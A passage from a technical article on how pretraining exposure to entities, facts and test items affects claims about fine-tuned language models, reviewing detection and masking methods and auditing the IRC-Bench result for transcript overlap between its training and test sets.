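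Adding distance examples to another task's examples even did harm. Park fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, and the pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of their two tasks alone. In those models, the positions Park read from the internal state for Atlantis cities were off by nearly ten times as much as in models trained on other pairs. When he included Atlantis in pretraining, the model placed its cities as accurately as any others. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports the same pattern with synthetic cities.

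This is a small model of an artificial world, and Park does not know why distance behaves differently. But the result is a reason to be careful about the common assumption that a model has learned about an entity if it can answer one kind of question about it. Pretraining connects facts to many tasks at once, while a model may be able to use facts from a narrow fine-tuning set only in the task it was fine-tuned on.

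### The same fine-tuning on 278 pretrained models

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park show that even identical pretraining data doesn't guarantee the same result. They pretrained 278 copies of such a model on 5,175 cities, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, then fine-tuned every copy to give the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups, so it held out combinations of cities rather than the cities themselves.

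The copies predicted the pretraining data almost equally well, with final losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Most copies, including many that failed on the new combinations, did well on further examples of the familiar kind (median 89%). For most copies, changing the fine-tuning random seed changed the results much less.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the model's internal map of the cities. Giving a model the true coordinates raised its accuracy on new combinations from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor copies to imitate the internal state of a good one, and these reached 27% and 28% after fine-tuning. A poor copy trained to imitate the good copy's outputs reached only about 7%. A similar transfer worked in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models pretrained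 on ordinary text.

A score after fine-tuning therefore depends on both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning method. A team comparing two methods should start both from the same pretrained model, and should repeat the comparison on several pretrained models before claiming that one method is better in general.

### The entity, the fact and the test item

Pretraining exposure can mean three things, and people often mention only one of them:

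- **The entity.** The text mentions Astrid Lindgren, perhaps as the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, but never where she was born.
- **The fact.** The text states, in any wording, that she was born in Sweden.
- **The test item.** The text contains the question "In what country was Astrid Lindgren born?" together with its answer, perhaps because somebody published the test set online.

Pretraining text about an entity can still help a model even if it never states the tested fact. A model that has read about Lindgren's Swedish childhood can infer the country, and a model that knows Munich is in Europe can answer "crab" for Munich after learning Mehri and Schütze's random pairing of continents and animals. Whether any of this is a flaw depends on what the test results are used to claim.

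| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Entity in pretraining | Fact in pretraining | Test item in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can answer questions about well-known people | Needed | Needed | Flaw |
| Fine-tuning taught it to produce facts it had read | Needed | Needed | Flaw |
| It can apply a new rule to entities it knows | Needed | Flaw | Flaw |
| It can find answers in a passage | Usually harmless | Flaw | Flaw |
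| It works on new entities | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw |

Exposure to test items weakens every claim in the table, and fine-tuning can hide where the effect of that exposure comes from. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, using 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version, they put five copies of two test sets, one of school mathematics problems and one of short programming tasks, into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped when training reached the test items, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the advantage over models trained without them had almost disappeared.

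Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both versions on the official training sets, which contained no test items. The advantage returned, usually at 2 to 4 percentage points. After ordinary fine-tuning, it appeared only on the test sets that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked. The differences are small, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

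Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, otherwise one of the best baselines, can therefore mislead. The untuned model may show no sign of having seen the test items. When its score rises after fine-tuning on clean data, the team will naturally credit the fine-tuning with the whole gain, including the part that came from test items in the pretraining text.

### Is it fair for the model to know the entity?

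One view is that knowledge from pretraining is part of the system being tested. The model will still have that knowledge when it is deployed, so a test that excluded it would understate how well the model serves users who ask about well-known people. Some tasks, such as IRC-Bench's task of naming the place in a reminiscence, require it.

The opposing view is that knowledge from pretraining can supply an answer the model was meant to infer. In a test of whether a model can find a birthplace in a biography, a model that learned Lindgren's birthplace in pretraining can answer correctly without using the biography. Tests that ask for predictions of past events have the same problem. A model asked to forecast a company's 2019 share price may reproduce the price from its pretraining data, which finance researchers call look-ahead bias.

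Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether the entities people ask about in use will have had similar exposure in the pretraining text. A museum whose visitors ask about famous painters can treat the model's knowledge of other famous painters as a legitimate advantage. A price-comparison site can't rely on such knowledge for products released after pretraining ended, because the model will know nothing about them, however well it did on older ones. For a service whose users ask mainly about obscure people, a test on famous ones is too easy even if the pretraining text covered both. With Gemini-3-Pro's recall rates, testing on famous people instead of obscure ones would by itself raise the score from 60% to 84%.

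## Testing for and reducing knowledge from pretraining

A team that wants to know how much of a score comes from pretraining can measure how much text about each held-out entity was in the pretraining data, or change the test so that knowledge from that text no longer helps. Every method has drawbacks and misses something, and most ways of removing exposure also change something else about the test.

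### Counting mentions in the pretraining text

If the pretraining text is public, the team can search it for each entity's name. A plain search misses passages that use another name or a pronoun, and adding aliases brings in passages about other things. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Writers also call it "the Bills", "the team" or just "Buffalo", which can also mean a city or an animal.

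Gottesman and colleagues instead linked the mentions in English Wikipedia to Wikidata identifiers, using hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities from context (entity linking), and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. They then trained models on the same text, so anyone can look up which passages about an entity were in a model's training data. In a test on 1,000 entities, this index found more relevant passages than string search for 66% to 80% of them, depending on the kind of search. Even when the index returned many passages per entity, a language model judged over 97% of them relevant, compared with 84% for a search on the exact main name and 27% for one that included aliases and ignored capitalization.

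The entity linking took eight high-end GPUs five days for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which many current models exceed, would take the same GPUs about 38 years. A compromise that takes less compute is to search the corpus for all of an entity's names and run entity linking only on the passages found.

For a question about a fact, such as which country Astrid Lindgren was born in, the team should count the passages that mention both the entity and the answer, here Lindgren and Sweden. In the largest model that Gottesman and colleagues trained, this count tracked accuracy better than the entity's page views or the number of passages that mention the entity. But a passage can mention Lindgren and Sweden without saying she was born there, and even if no passage mentions both, the model may have inferred the country from the name of her home town.

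Most developers don't publish their pretraining text, which is the biggest limitation. A team can search a public corpus instead. Many mentions of an entity there suggest that a closed model was also trained on text about it, but finding none is weak evidence that the model wasn't.

### A check on 600 held-out entities

Even researchers who control all the training text can be wrong about what it leaves out. For the synthetic-text model in *It's All Training*, the researchers searched all 77.9 million training examples for the titles of the 600 held-out Wikipedia articles. They found 298 of the titles, a median of 114 times each. Also searching for the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages raised the number of matched entities to 360, leaving 240 with no match.

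The researchers argue that these counts overstate exposure. The title "The 1" matched 87,597 times, mostly as an ordinary phrase, and "Mario Bros." matched inside longer names. Their claim that the matches carry no facts is probably too strong, since a passing mention often shows what kind of thing the entity is. The search could also miss exposure, because it required exact spelling and skipped names of fewer than five characters.

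The table shows how often the synthetic-text model and OLMoE, the comparison model trained on web text, declined to give information about an entity.

| Entities | Number | Synthetic-text model declined | OLMoE declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the source articles | 500 | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| All held-out entities | 600 | 66.8% | 7.2% |
| Title never occurs in the synthetic text | 302 | 74.2% | 11.9% |
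| Neither title nor alias occurs | 240 | 76.7% | 14.6% |

Removing the matched entities raised the synthetic-text model's rate by 10 points. OLMoE's rate also rose, by 7 points, although the search did not cover its training text. The remaining entities are therefore more obscure in general, which probably explains much of the 10-point rise. A team that filters its test set this way should expect the remaining entities to be harder and also run a comparison model.

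The model still gave an answer for about a quarter of the 302 entities whose titles never occurred, and 55% of its checkable claims about them were correct. A few of these entities occurred under an alias, but many of the correct claims must have been guesses or inferences. So a correct statement about an entity doesn't prove that the model was trained on text about it.

### Asking the untuned model

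If the pretraining text is not available, the team can ask the model about each entity before fine-tuning it. The team should ask every test question in several wordings, sample several answers to each wording, and record which facts the model can already produce. Testing 1,000 questions with four wordings each and ten samples per wording requires 40,000 short answers, which costs little. If the task supplies a passage, the team should also ask the questions without it to see which ones the model can answer from memory.

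This method can miss facts that a model has stored but fails to produce, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often did in the study by Calderon and colleagues. It can also mistake a correct guess based on a person's name for stored knowledge. The team can estimate how often the model guesses correctly by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names.

The team can then split the held-out people by popularity, for instance into four groups of 50 by page views, and compare the gain from fine-tuning in each group. If a model finds birthplaces in biographies equally well for all four groups, recall probably contributes little. If it does much better on the famous people, recall is one explanation, but their biographies may also be clearer. The comparison is less informative for the largest models, because they have stored most facts about obscure people too. The error bars will also be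 wide with only 50 people per group.

### Membership inference for entities

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether particular data was in its training set. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, apply it to entities instead of individual texts. Their method needs only the model's written answers. They give the model a name, with up to 20 related names, dates or places as clues, and ask who the person is. In the highest-scoring version, they repeat the prompt 14 times with the clues reordered each time and measure how similar the answers are. The idea is that a model trained on text about the person will keep returning to the same facts, while one that wasn't will give scattered answers.

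Zhu and Yang tested the method on OpenLLaMA-7B, whose pretraining text is public, using 1,000 people from that text (members) and 1,000 constructed non-members. The best AUC (the probability that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member) was 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations. They suggest that text about organisations is more scattered, so the model forms weaker associations.

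The non-members are a serious weakness. Zhu and Yang made each one by joining the first half of one real name to the second half of another, and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen Wikipedia page. An equivalent here would be "Astrid Turing" with 20 unrelated clues. A real person's clues all come from that person's own page, so they fit together. A model trained on no text about an obscure novelist might still give consistent answers if the prompt named her publisher, home town and books. The method may therefore partly detect whether the clues fit together. When Zhu and Yang tried it on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the model's output sometimes included a comment that the clues for non-members looked like a random assortment.

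The AUC of 0.97 therefore measures how well the method separates people who have Wikipedia articles from mixed-up names. A team choosing new entities has to separate real people who appear in the pretraining text from real people who don't, which is probably harder.

Even at its reported accuracy, the method would leave many exposed entities in a test set. Suppose that 180 of 200 candidates were in the pretraining text and that the method is wrong 7% of the time in each direction, in line with its best balanced accuracy of 93%. It would accept about 13 exposed candidates and 19 new ones, so about 40% of the entities it accepted as new would have been in the pretraining text. A stricter threshold would accept fewer exposed entities but reject more of the new ones.

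Membership scores can also pick up differences between models. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) computed five kinds of score for seven language models on prompts about 50 large American companies. It tested whether the scores could show which models had a given date in their training period. The raw scores gave AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99, but mostly because they identified the model. Adjusting for each model's usual score level reduced the AUCs to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

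An earlier version of the same paper reported that filtering forecasts with such scores improved a trading strategy by 49%. Roy and colleagues withdrew that result after finding errors in their backtest, including trading costs charged to the baselines but not to their own method. A team that uses membership inference should first test it on the same model, with comparable entities whose membership status the team already knows.

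### Entities from after the cutoff

The most direct way to avoid exposure is to test on entities that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. The price-comparison site could test on products released since then. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several benchmarks, such as LiveBench, that add new questions over time for the same reason.

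The team should search for earlier mentions of each entity instead of relying on the date it became known. A person who became famous last month usually has an older trace online, such as a university page or a local sports report, and a new phone's name may differ from last year's model by only one digit. The team should also keep new entities apart from new facts about old entities. If Astrid Lindgren's childhood home reopened as a museum after the cutoff, a question about the opening would test a new fact, but the model would still have what it had learned about Lindgren in pretraining.

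New entities also have less text written about them than old ones, and recently famous people are younger and may come from different countries and occupations. A drop in accuracy on new entities could reflect any of these differences. To address this, the team can match old and new entities on category, passage length and answer frequency, and score both groups with the same model. The team also has to repeat the work for each new model, because today's new entities will be in the next model's pretraining text.

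### Invented entities

Invented entities never go out of date, and the team can make as many as it needs. No true facts about them exist, so the team has to supply the facts, either in a passage or in training text, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their invented biographies. Invented entities therefore suit tests of reading or reasoning but can't test recall from ordinary pretraining.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates made-up names of cities, drugs and diseases from the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers compare each name with databases and word lists, search the web for the place and medical names, and remove matches. They warn that they still can't guarantee every name is absent from pretraining, because they can't inspect all the training text.

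*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) could check whether names appeared in the pretraining data because it studies Pythia models, which were trained only on a public corpus called the Pile. For each relation, such as a company and its location, the researchers looked up 1,000 names, half real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median number of occurrences was 112 to 1,989 for the real names and 0 to 2 for the invented ones. The invented names were much rarer, but a median of 2 means that for at least one relation, at least half of them occurred in the corpus.

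Invented entities can also be less specific than real ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) collects more than 62,000 nonexistent terms and entities. Two people rated samples on a five-point scale, and the invented entities scored about as high as real ones for plausibility but significantly lower for specificity. A model might do worse on vague names for reasons unrelated to exposure.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) deals with the difference in content by building two versions of the same documents and tasks, one with real entities and one with invented ones. The gap between a model's scores on the two versions estimates how much stored knowledge contributes. A team can measure this gap before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the untuned model scores 75% on the real version and 50% on the invented one, and the fine-tuned model scores 85% and 70%. Fine-tuning added 20 points on the invented version, where stored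 knowledge couldn't help, and the gap shrank from 25 points to 15. That would be good evidence that the model had learned to use the documents.

### Random identifiers and swapped names

A quicker method is to replace each name in an existing test with a code such as ENT1. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniRel*, using a task where a model gets two entities and an extract from a database of facts, and has to list facts that connect the two. The extract contains everything the model needs. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on one database and tested them on others, including YAGO3-10. The table gives the share of answers on YAGO3-10 that connected the two entities.

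| Model | Real names | Random identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3B | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| Llama 8B | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models depend more on the meaning of names, while the Llama models depend more on the structure of the connections. But these drops don't measure memorised facts, because the codes also replaced the names of relations, turning "influenced by" into something like REL7. Codes also hide whether an entity is a person or a city, and long lists of similar codes are easy to mix up. A fairer test would replace only the entity names and keep their types, for example by writing PERSON1 and CITY1.

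Swapping real names keeps the text natural and can show where an answer came from. Suppose the team swaps the names in the biographies of Astrid Lindgren and Alan Turing, so that one passage now says Lindgren was born in London. When asked for her country of birth, a model that uses the passage will answer "United Kingdom", and one that relies on memory will answer "Sweden". With random identifiers or invented names, a wrong answer wouldn't show where it came from.

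However, a swapped passage is false, and it may be reasonable for a model not to rely on it, so the prompt should instruct the model to answer only from the passage. Other details in the passage can also reveal the swap. For example, the model may identify Turing if the biography still mentions Bletchley Park. Swaps work best between people of the same period, occupation and gender whose answers differ.

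### Forecasting the past in finance

Finance researchers have studied exposure closely because they usually test forecasts on past data. In a typical study, they give a model an old headline about a company, ask whether the news is good or bad for the share price, and compare the answer with what the price did next. If the pretraining text included information about the later price, the model's forecast may be recall, which is look-ahead bias. Holding out companies from fine-tuning doesn't prevent this bias, because the pretraining text also covers the held-out companies' past.

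Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall by taking the headline away. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure of recall is

*L* = P(up) + P(down),

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to each word as its answer. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name, the symbol and the date of the rise, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

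The average of *L* was well above zero for the years before the model's cutoff in December 2023 and close to zero for the year after it. This fits with *L* reflecting what the model has read, but the drop could also be partly due to a tendency to answer "unknown" for any date after the cutoff. A high *L* shows only that the model commits to an answer, which may be wrong.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether forecasts from headlines were more accurate where *L* was high. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the model's verdict, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When *L* was one standard deviation higher, this effect grew by 0.067 points, about a third. In a second task, predicting companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, the corresponding effect grew by about 12%. Neither pattern was statistically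 significant after the cutoff.

Famous events may both leave stronger memories and have more informative headlines, which could also explain the pattern. The pattern's absence after the cutoff is only weak evidence against this explanation, because *L* is then almost always near zero and varies little. The method takes little compute, but the team needs access to the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

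### Masking and entity neutering

The usual remedy is to hide the company's identity. In simple masking, software replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders, so that "Apple" becomes ORG_1 and "Tim Cook" becomes PERSON_1. Entity neutering is more thorough. A language model masks the text, and then a model is prompted in a separate request to name the company and the date. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text before another test. This cycle can run up to three times, with more aggressive masking each time.

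In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the information lost with both methods. They had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and estimate the probability that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within 12 months. The model's training cutoff was October 2023, and the 2,488 calls in the main sample dated from November 2023 to December 2024, so its training data can't have included the outcomes. If masking only removed look-ahead bias, it should have made no difference on these calls.

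| Measure | Original text | Simple masking | Entity neutering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that GPT-4o-mini could still name | Not masked | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| Dates that it could still identify | Not masked | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Extra downgrade risk when the model's estimate is one standard deviation higher | 6.1 points | 4.7 points | 4.9 points |

Both methods weakened the forecasts by about a fifth. When Wu and colleagues used the original and masked estimates together, the masked ones added no detectable information. Keeping numbers, or the names of people and organisations, recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping places. To explain the lost accuracy, the paper gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful management at a profitable technology company, and masking can make the two announcements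 identical.

To see how masking changed the forecasts, Wu and colleagues had the model score ten credit-risk factors for each call and quote a passage to support each score. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model citing different evidence or none, and 59% to it judging the same passage differently.

For a call in 2024, what the model had read about the company up to 2023 was legitimate background, and only knowledge of the outcome would have been a flaw. Masking entities removes both kinds of knowledge. If a study has only older data, a drop in accuracy after masking could therefore mean less look-ahead bias or less useful information, and researchers can't tell which from the drop alone.

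Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the documents that masking has distorted most. Let *R* and *A* be the estimates from the original and masked text, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *ρ* be their correlation, which was about 0.90 here. The gap for a document is

|*A*/*ρ* − *R*|.

For a call with *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.45, the gap is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. The masked estimates predicted downgrades less well where the gap was large. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes, so a team can run it on any text it has masked.

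### What masking leaves behind

Masking can remove information and still fail to hide the company. After simple masking, GPT-4o-mini still named two-thirds of the companies. The 9% figure for entity neutering is probably too optimistic, because GPT-4o-mini did the masking, the tests during masking and the final test. A stronger model might recognise many more companies.

Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, removed the company name, executives' names and web addresses from the opening of a 2015 earnings call by the chip maker AMD. Many language models could still identify the company because the text mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York, although none of these details would identify it alone.

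Greve and Sablica break up such combinations by swapping details between similar passages from different companies. The AMD event might move to Texas in late March, while another company gets New York and May 6. Each date and place still occurs as often across the whole collection. The method made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies. However, it puts false statements into the text and can produce unlikely combinations. It also assumes that only names, dates and similar details identify a company, not the executives' way of speaking.

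### How large is the bias?

The evidence on the size of look-ahead bias conflicts. Wu and colleagues also tested calls from the year before the cutoff and found that the original text predicted downgrades no better in that year than after the cutoff, which suggests little or no bias. But their estimate is imprecise, and the reported figures are also consistent with a bias that made the relationship between the text and downgrades up to about 40% stronger before the cutoff.

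Another approach is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models with 1.3 billion parameters. On 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in the models' signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The difference was 0.295 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.261 for Gemma-3-4B, two larger models without a strict cutoff. Since the larger models had no clear advantage, look-ahead bias probably contributed little to their forecasts.

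Gao and colleagues found a clearer effect, but with a 70-billion-parameter model, which has probably memorised far more. The type of question also matters, because much of the press will have reported Kodak's rise, while few articles discuss an ordinary company's credit rating. A result for one model and task therefore may not apply to another.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (November 2026) masks the text, measures how often a model still identifies the company, and preregisters a test on news published after the models' release. A team that fine-tunes models could do the same with its held-out entities. Preregistration stops the team from choosing the test period after seeing the results.

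### Matching the check to the claim

No single check suits every claim, because exposure that is a flaw for one claim is necessary for another.

| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer questions about well-known people | Search for the test questions in the pretraining text; score people by popularity | Reworded copies of the questions |
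| Fine-tuning taught it to produce facts it had read | Ask the untuned model in several wordings; count passages that mention both the person and the answer | Stored facts the untuned model can't produce; lucky guesses |
| It can apply a new rule to entities it knows | Assign the rule's answers at random, so that pretraining text can't contain them | Entities the model doesn't know well enough to apply the rule |
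| It can find answers in a passage | Remove the passage; swap names between passages or invent them | Details that still identify the entity |
| It works on new entities | Use entities from after the cutoff, and search for earlier mentions | Differences in difficulty between new and old entities |
| It can forecast outcomes for real companies | Keep the names and use outcomes from after the cutoff | Small effects, because the period is short |
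| It could have forecast outcomes before the cutoff | Ask for the outcome without the text; mask the text and measure how often a model still names the company | Memories that neither test brings out; information lost in masking |

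## A worked audit of one fine-tuning result

IRC-Bench is a good subject for an audit because Aperstein and colleagues used an entity-level split, reported a large gain from fine-tuning, and released most of what a reviewer needs to check the result. Its short first-person narratives never name the entity the model must identify. In one, where the answer is Montgomery Ward, a speaker who left the Navy in 1966 remembers working in the warehouse of "a national department store in Redwood City".

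The narratives come from 1,994 oral-history transcripts in 11 collections, on subjects such as military service, immigration and the Great Depression. GPT-4.1-mini listed the entities in each transcript, wrote a summary of each in three to five sentences, and rewrote the summary without the entity's name. This produced 25,136 examples about 12,337 entities. A 70/10/20 split by entity put 17,971 examples in the training set and 4,633 examples, covering about 2,468 entities, in the test set.

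The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters (here 6.5 million) and leaves the original model unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test set under four scoring rules, from strictest to loosest. The third rule also accepts an answer that contains the right name or is part of it, and the fourth also accepts an answer that shares at least half of its words with the right name.

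| Model | Exact name | Or an alias | Or part of the name | Or half the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 13.92 | 14.81 | 19.47 | 20.18 |
| Llama, five examples | 17.83 | 18.80 | 24.61 | 25.66 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 38.94 | 41.42 | 47.90 | 51.59 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 27.02 | 33.30 | 33.30 | 35.05 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 31.62 | 38.94 | 38.94 | 41.10 |

### The case for the result

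Aperstein and colleagues call the gain "genuine generalization of the implicit-to-entity mapping". They say fine-tuning taught the model the form of the answer, which combinations of cues identify an entity, and what type of entity to expect. They consider pretraining knowledge of the entities part of the task, which is reasonable for an archive that wants to index interviews.

The split is stricter than most because the answer is the entity itself, so holding out entities also holds out answers. A model that always gave the most common training answer, which was the largest shortcut in the invented dataset of 1,000 people, would score zero on exact names here.

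The gain is not due to chance either. It is 21 percentage points over Llama with five examples, and the standard error of the fine-tuned model's score would be about one point even if the test set had only one independent example per entity.

Results from a second model support the same conclusion. This small retrieval model chooses among descriptions of all 12,337 entities, and its accuracy rose from 16.64% before fine-tuning to 35.38% afterward. It receives a description of every test entity, so it depends less on what it learned about those entities in pretraining.

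### Names and aliases

Fine-tuning may have taught Llama the benchmark's preferred names, such as "United States Marine Corps" instead of "USMC". The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o prompted with five examples shrinks from 7.3 points when only exact names count to 2.5 when aliases also count, which suggests naming explains much of the lead. The remaining 2.5 points are close to the margin of error, which would be about ±2 points if all the answers were independent. The paper's significance tests don't include the fine-tuned model.

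However, the 2.5-point figure is doubtful. GPT-4o's alias score is identical to its score under the next, looser rule, both with and without examples. It would be odd if none of its 4,633 answers matched only part of a name, when 5 to 6 percent of Llama's did. The GPT-4o alias scores may therefore include partial matches by mistake. Anyone with the saved answers could settle this by scoring both models again with the same code. Under the two looser rules, the fine-tuned model leads by 9.0 and 10.5 points.

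An earlier draft, from April, had a related problem. Aperstein and colleagues ranked the fine-tuned Llama first by comparing its score under the loosest rule, 51.59%, with the retrieval model's alias score, 42.80%. The later version uses alias scores for both models, which puts the retrieval model slightly ahead.

Differences in naming explain little of the gain over untuned Llama. When aliases count as correct, the untuned model scores 18.80% with five examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model scores 41.42%. The gap grows as the scoring becomes more lenient, from 21.1 points on exact names to 25.9 under the loosest rule. This comparison is more important than the one with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o got five examples and the fine-tuned model got 17,971.

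### Knowledge, answer types and places

Elicitation probably explains much of the gain. No test entity was ever a training answer, so the fine-tuned model must have got the names from pretraining or from the text of the training narratives. GPT-4o very probably stores information about more of these entities than an 8-billion-parameter model does, yet it scored lower, which suggests that many of its errors came from failing to identify what the task required. For example, it answered "COVID-19 pandemic" to a narrative whose answer was "Telehealth".

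*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) studied facts that models stop producing after fine-tuning, and found that most of these elicitation failures were answers in the wrong format or too wordy, rather than wrong entities. Form matters less in the result audited here. GPT-4.1-mini sorted 200 of the wrong answers that Llama gave when prompted with five examples, and classed only 1.5% as partial matches and none as empty or hallucinated. In 35% of them, Llama had named the wrong type of entity, such as a place instead of a person.

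These figures allow a rough estimate of how much learning the right type could add. Under the loosest rule, Llama with five examples named the wrong type on about 26% of the test. It was right on 25.7% of the whole test, or about 35% of the cases where it had the right type. If fine-tuning had corrected every type error and taught nothing else, the score would have risen to about 35%, roughly a third of the way to 51.6%. The true contribution is probably smaller, since narratives that leave the type unclear are likely to be harder in other ways too.

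Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to spot where GPT-4.1-mini removed a name. In the Montgomery Ward narrative, the town keeps its name while the store becomes a vague phrase, which shows that the store is the thing to identify. People telling their own stories leave many things unnamed and don't mark one of them as the answer. Aperstein and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten narratives are no substitute for references that people wrote themselves.

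Places make up 47.3% of the examples and 45% of the test set, so a model could gain a lot by improving only on places. The paper doesn't give the fine-tuned model's score for each type. But if the whole gain over Llama without examples had come from places, the fine-tuned model would have named 88% of them correctly under the loosest rule, twice GPT-4o's 44%, so some of the gain almost certainly came from other types. The fine-tuned model may do poorly on people, since GPT-4o with five examples named only 24% of them.

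### The same transcripts on both sides

The split puts each entity in only one set, but examples from the same transcript can be in different sets. The pipeline wrote one narrative for each entity in a transcript. The 25,136 examples come from 1,601 transcripts, or about 16 per transcript. The split assigned them to training, development or test by entity, so a typical transcript supplied about 11 training examples and three test examples.

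By the overlap formula given earlier, with transcripts in place of entities, a test example from a transcript with *k* examples is isolated, meaning that no other example from its transcript is in training, with probability 0.3^(*k* − 1). For *k* = 16, that is about one in 70 million. Transcripts vary in length, but the share of isolated examples stays small however the examples are distributed. A transcript contributes *k* × 0.3^(*k* − 1) to the expected number of isolated examples, which is at most 1. At most 1,601 of the 25,136 examples, or 6.4%, would therefore be isolated, so at least about 94% of test examples should share a transcript with training examples.

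This is an inference from how the dataset was built, and it assumes that entities were assigned at random. The paper doesn't mention shared transcripts, even in its list of limitations. The limitations in Apartsin, Moran and Aperstein's *NeurIPS Paper Checklist*, a form that accompanies a conference submission, are also about other matters, such as the restriction to English.

The same thing happened in a pilot collection described in *SHELF* (2026), where eight text generators each wrote one document for each of the same 600 briefs. Splitting by document put 598 of the 600 briefs on both sides of the split.

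Shared transcripts matter because training narratives can name the test answers. The paper guarantees only that a test entity is never a training *answer*, and the rewriting instructions require removing the target's name but keeping the other people, places and events. If the Montgomery Ward narrative is in the training set and Redwood City is a test entity, the model has trained on text that connects Redwood City with the Navy, 1966 and a warehouse job. The test narrative might then describe a warehouse job in "a California city" after the speaker left the Navy in 1966. The model could recall the answer from the training narrative instead of inferring it from the clues.

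The split of these two entities is hypothetical, but the paper shows that such mentions occur. Hawaii is a correct answer in the test set, and the paper's main example, a narrative about the attack on Pearl Harbor, still mentions "a naval base in Hawaii". The checklist describes the narratives as "derivative summaries rather than verbatim transcript excerpts", and summarizing may reduce copied wording. But the pipeline used a single request to generate the summaries for all the entities in a transcript, so details and phrases may well recur among them.

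How easily the model could store such a mention depends on which words it was trained to predict. The researchers used the trainer from TRL, a software library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says the trainer by default teaches the model to predict only the answers if the data separates them from the prompts. Mintlify's *sft trainer*, a copy of the guide, says the trainer teaches the model to predict all the text if the data is plain text. The paper prints each narrative and its answer as a single text and describes the objective as standard language modeling, so the model probably also learned to predict the narratives, including any test names in them.

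A name learned this way can turn up in answers to other questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on a text mentioning the color vermilion began to give "vermilion" as the color of unrelated things, such as polluted water. Still, fine-tuning on IRC-Bench made only two passes over the data and trained few parameters, which would limit how much the model memorised.

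### How much could shared transcripts add?

Evidence from other datasets is mixed. In Elangovan et al.'s protein dataset, splitting by document lowered F1 by 13.5 points. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, repeated item descriptions raised the scores of trained word-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 points across all 24 comparisons.

Two other checks found almost no effect. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) compared a split that could put variants of one passage on both sides (61.9% accuracy) with one that kept them together (63.0%). In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), training and test problems shared no identifiers, but 31.4% of the test rows had the same problem text as a training row. The detection rate was 0.961 on all test rows and 0.955 on those with new text.

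None of these effects is as large as the 21-point gain on IRC-Bench, so shared transcripts probably don't explain all of it. But the comparison is loose, because the shared text in those datasets didn't state the test answer, whereas the shared transcripts in IRC-Bench may.

### Checks that need no new training

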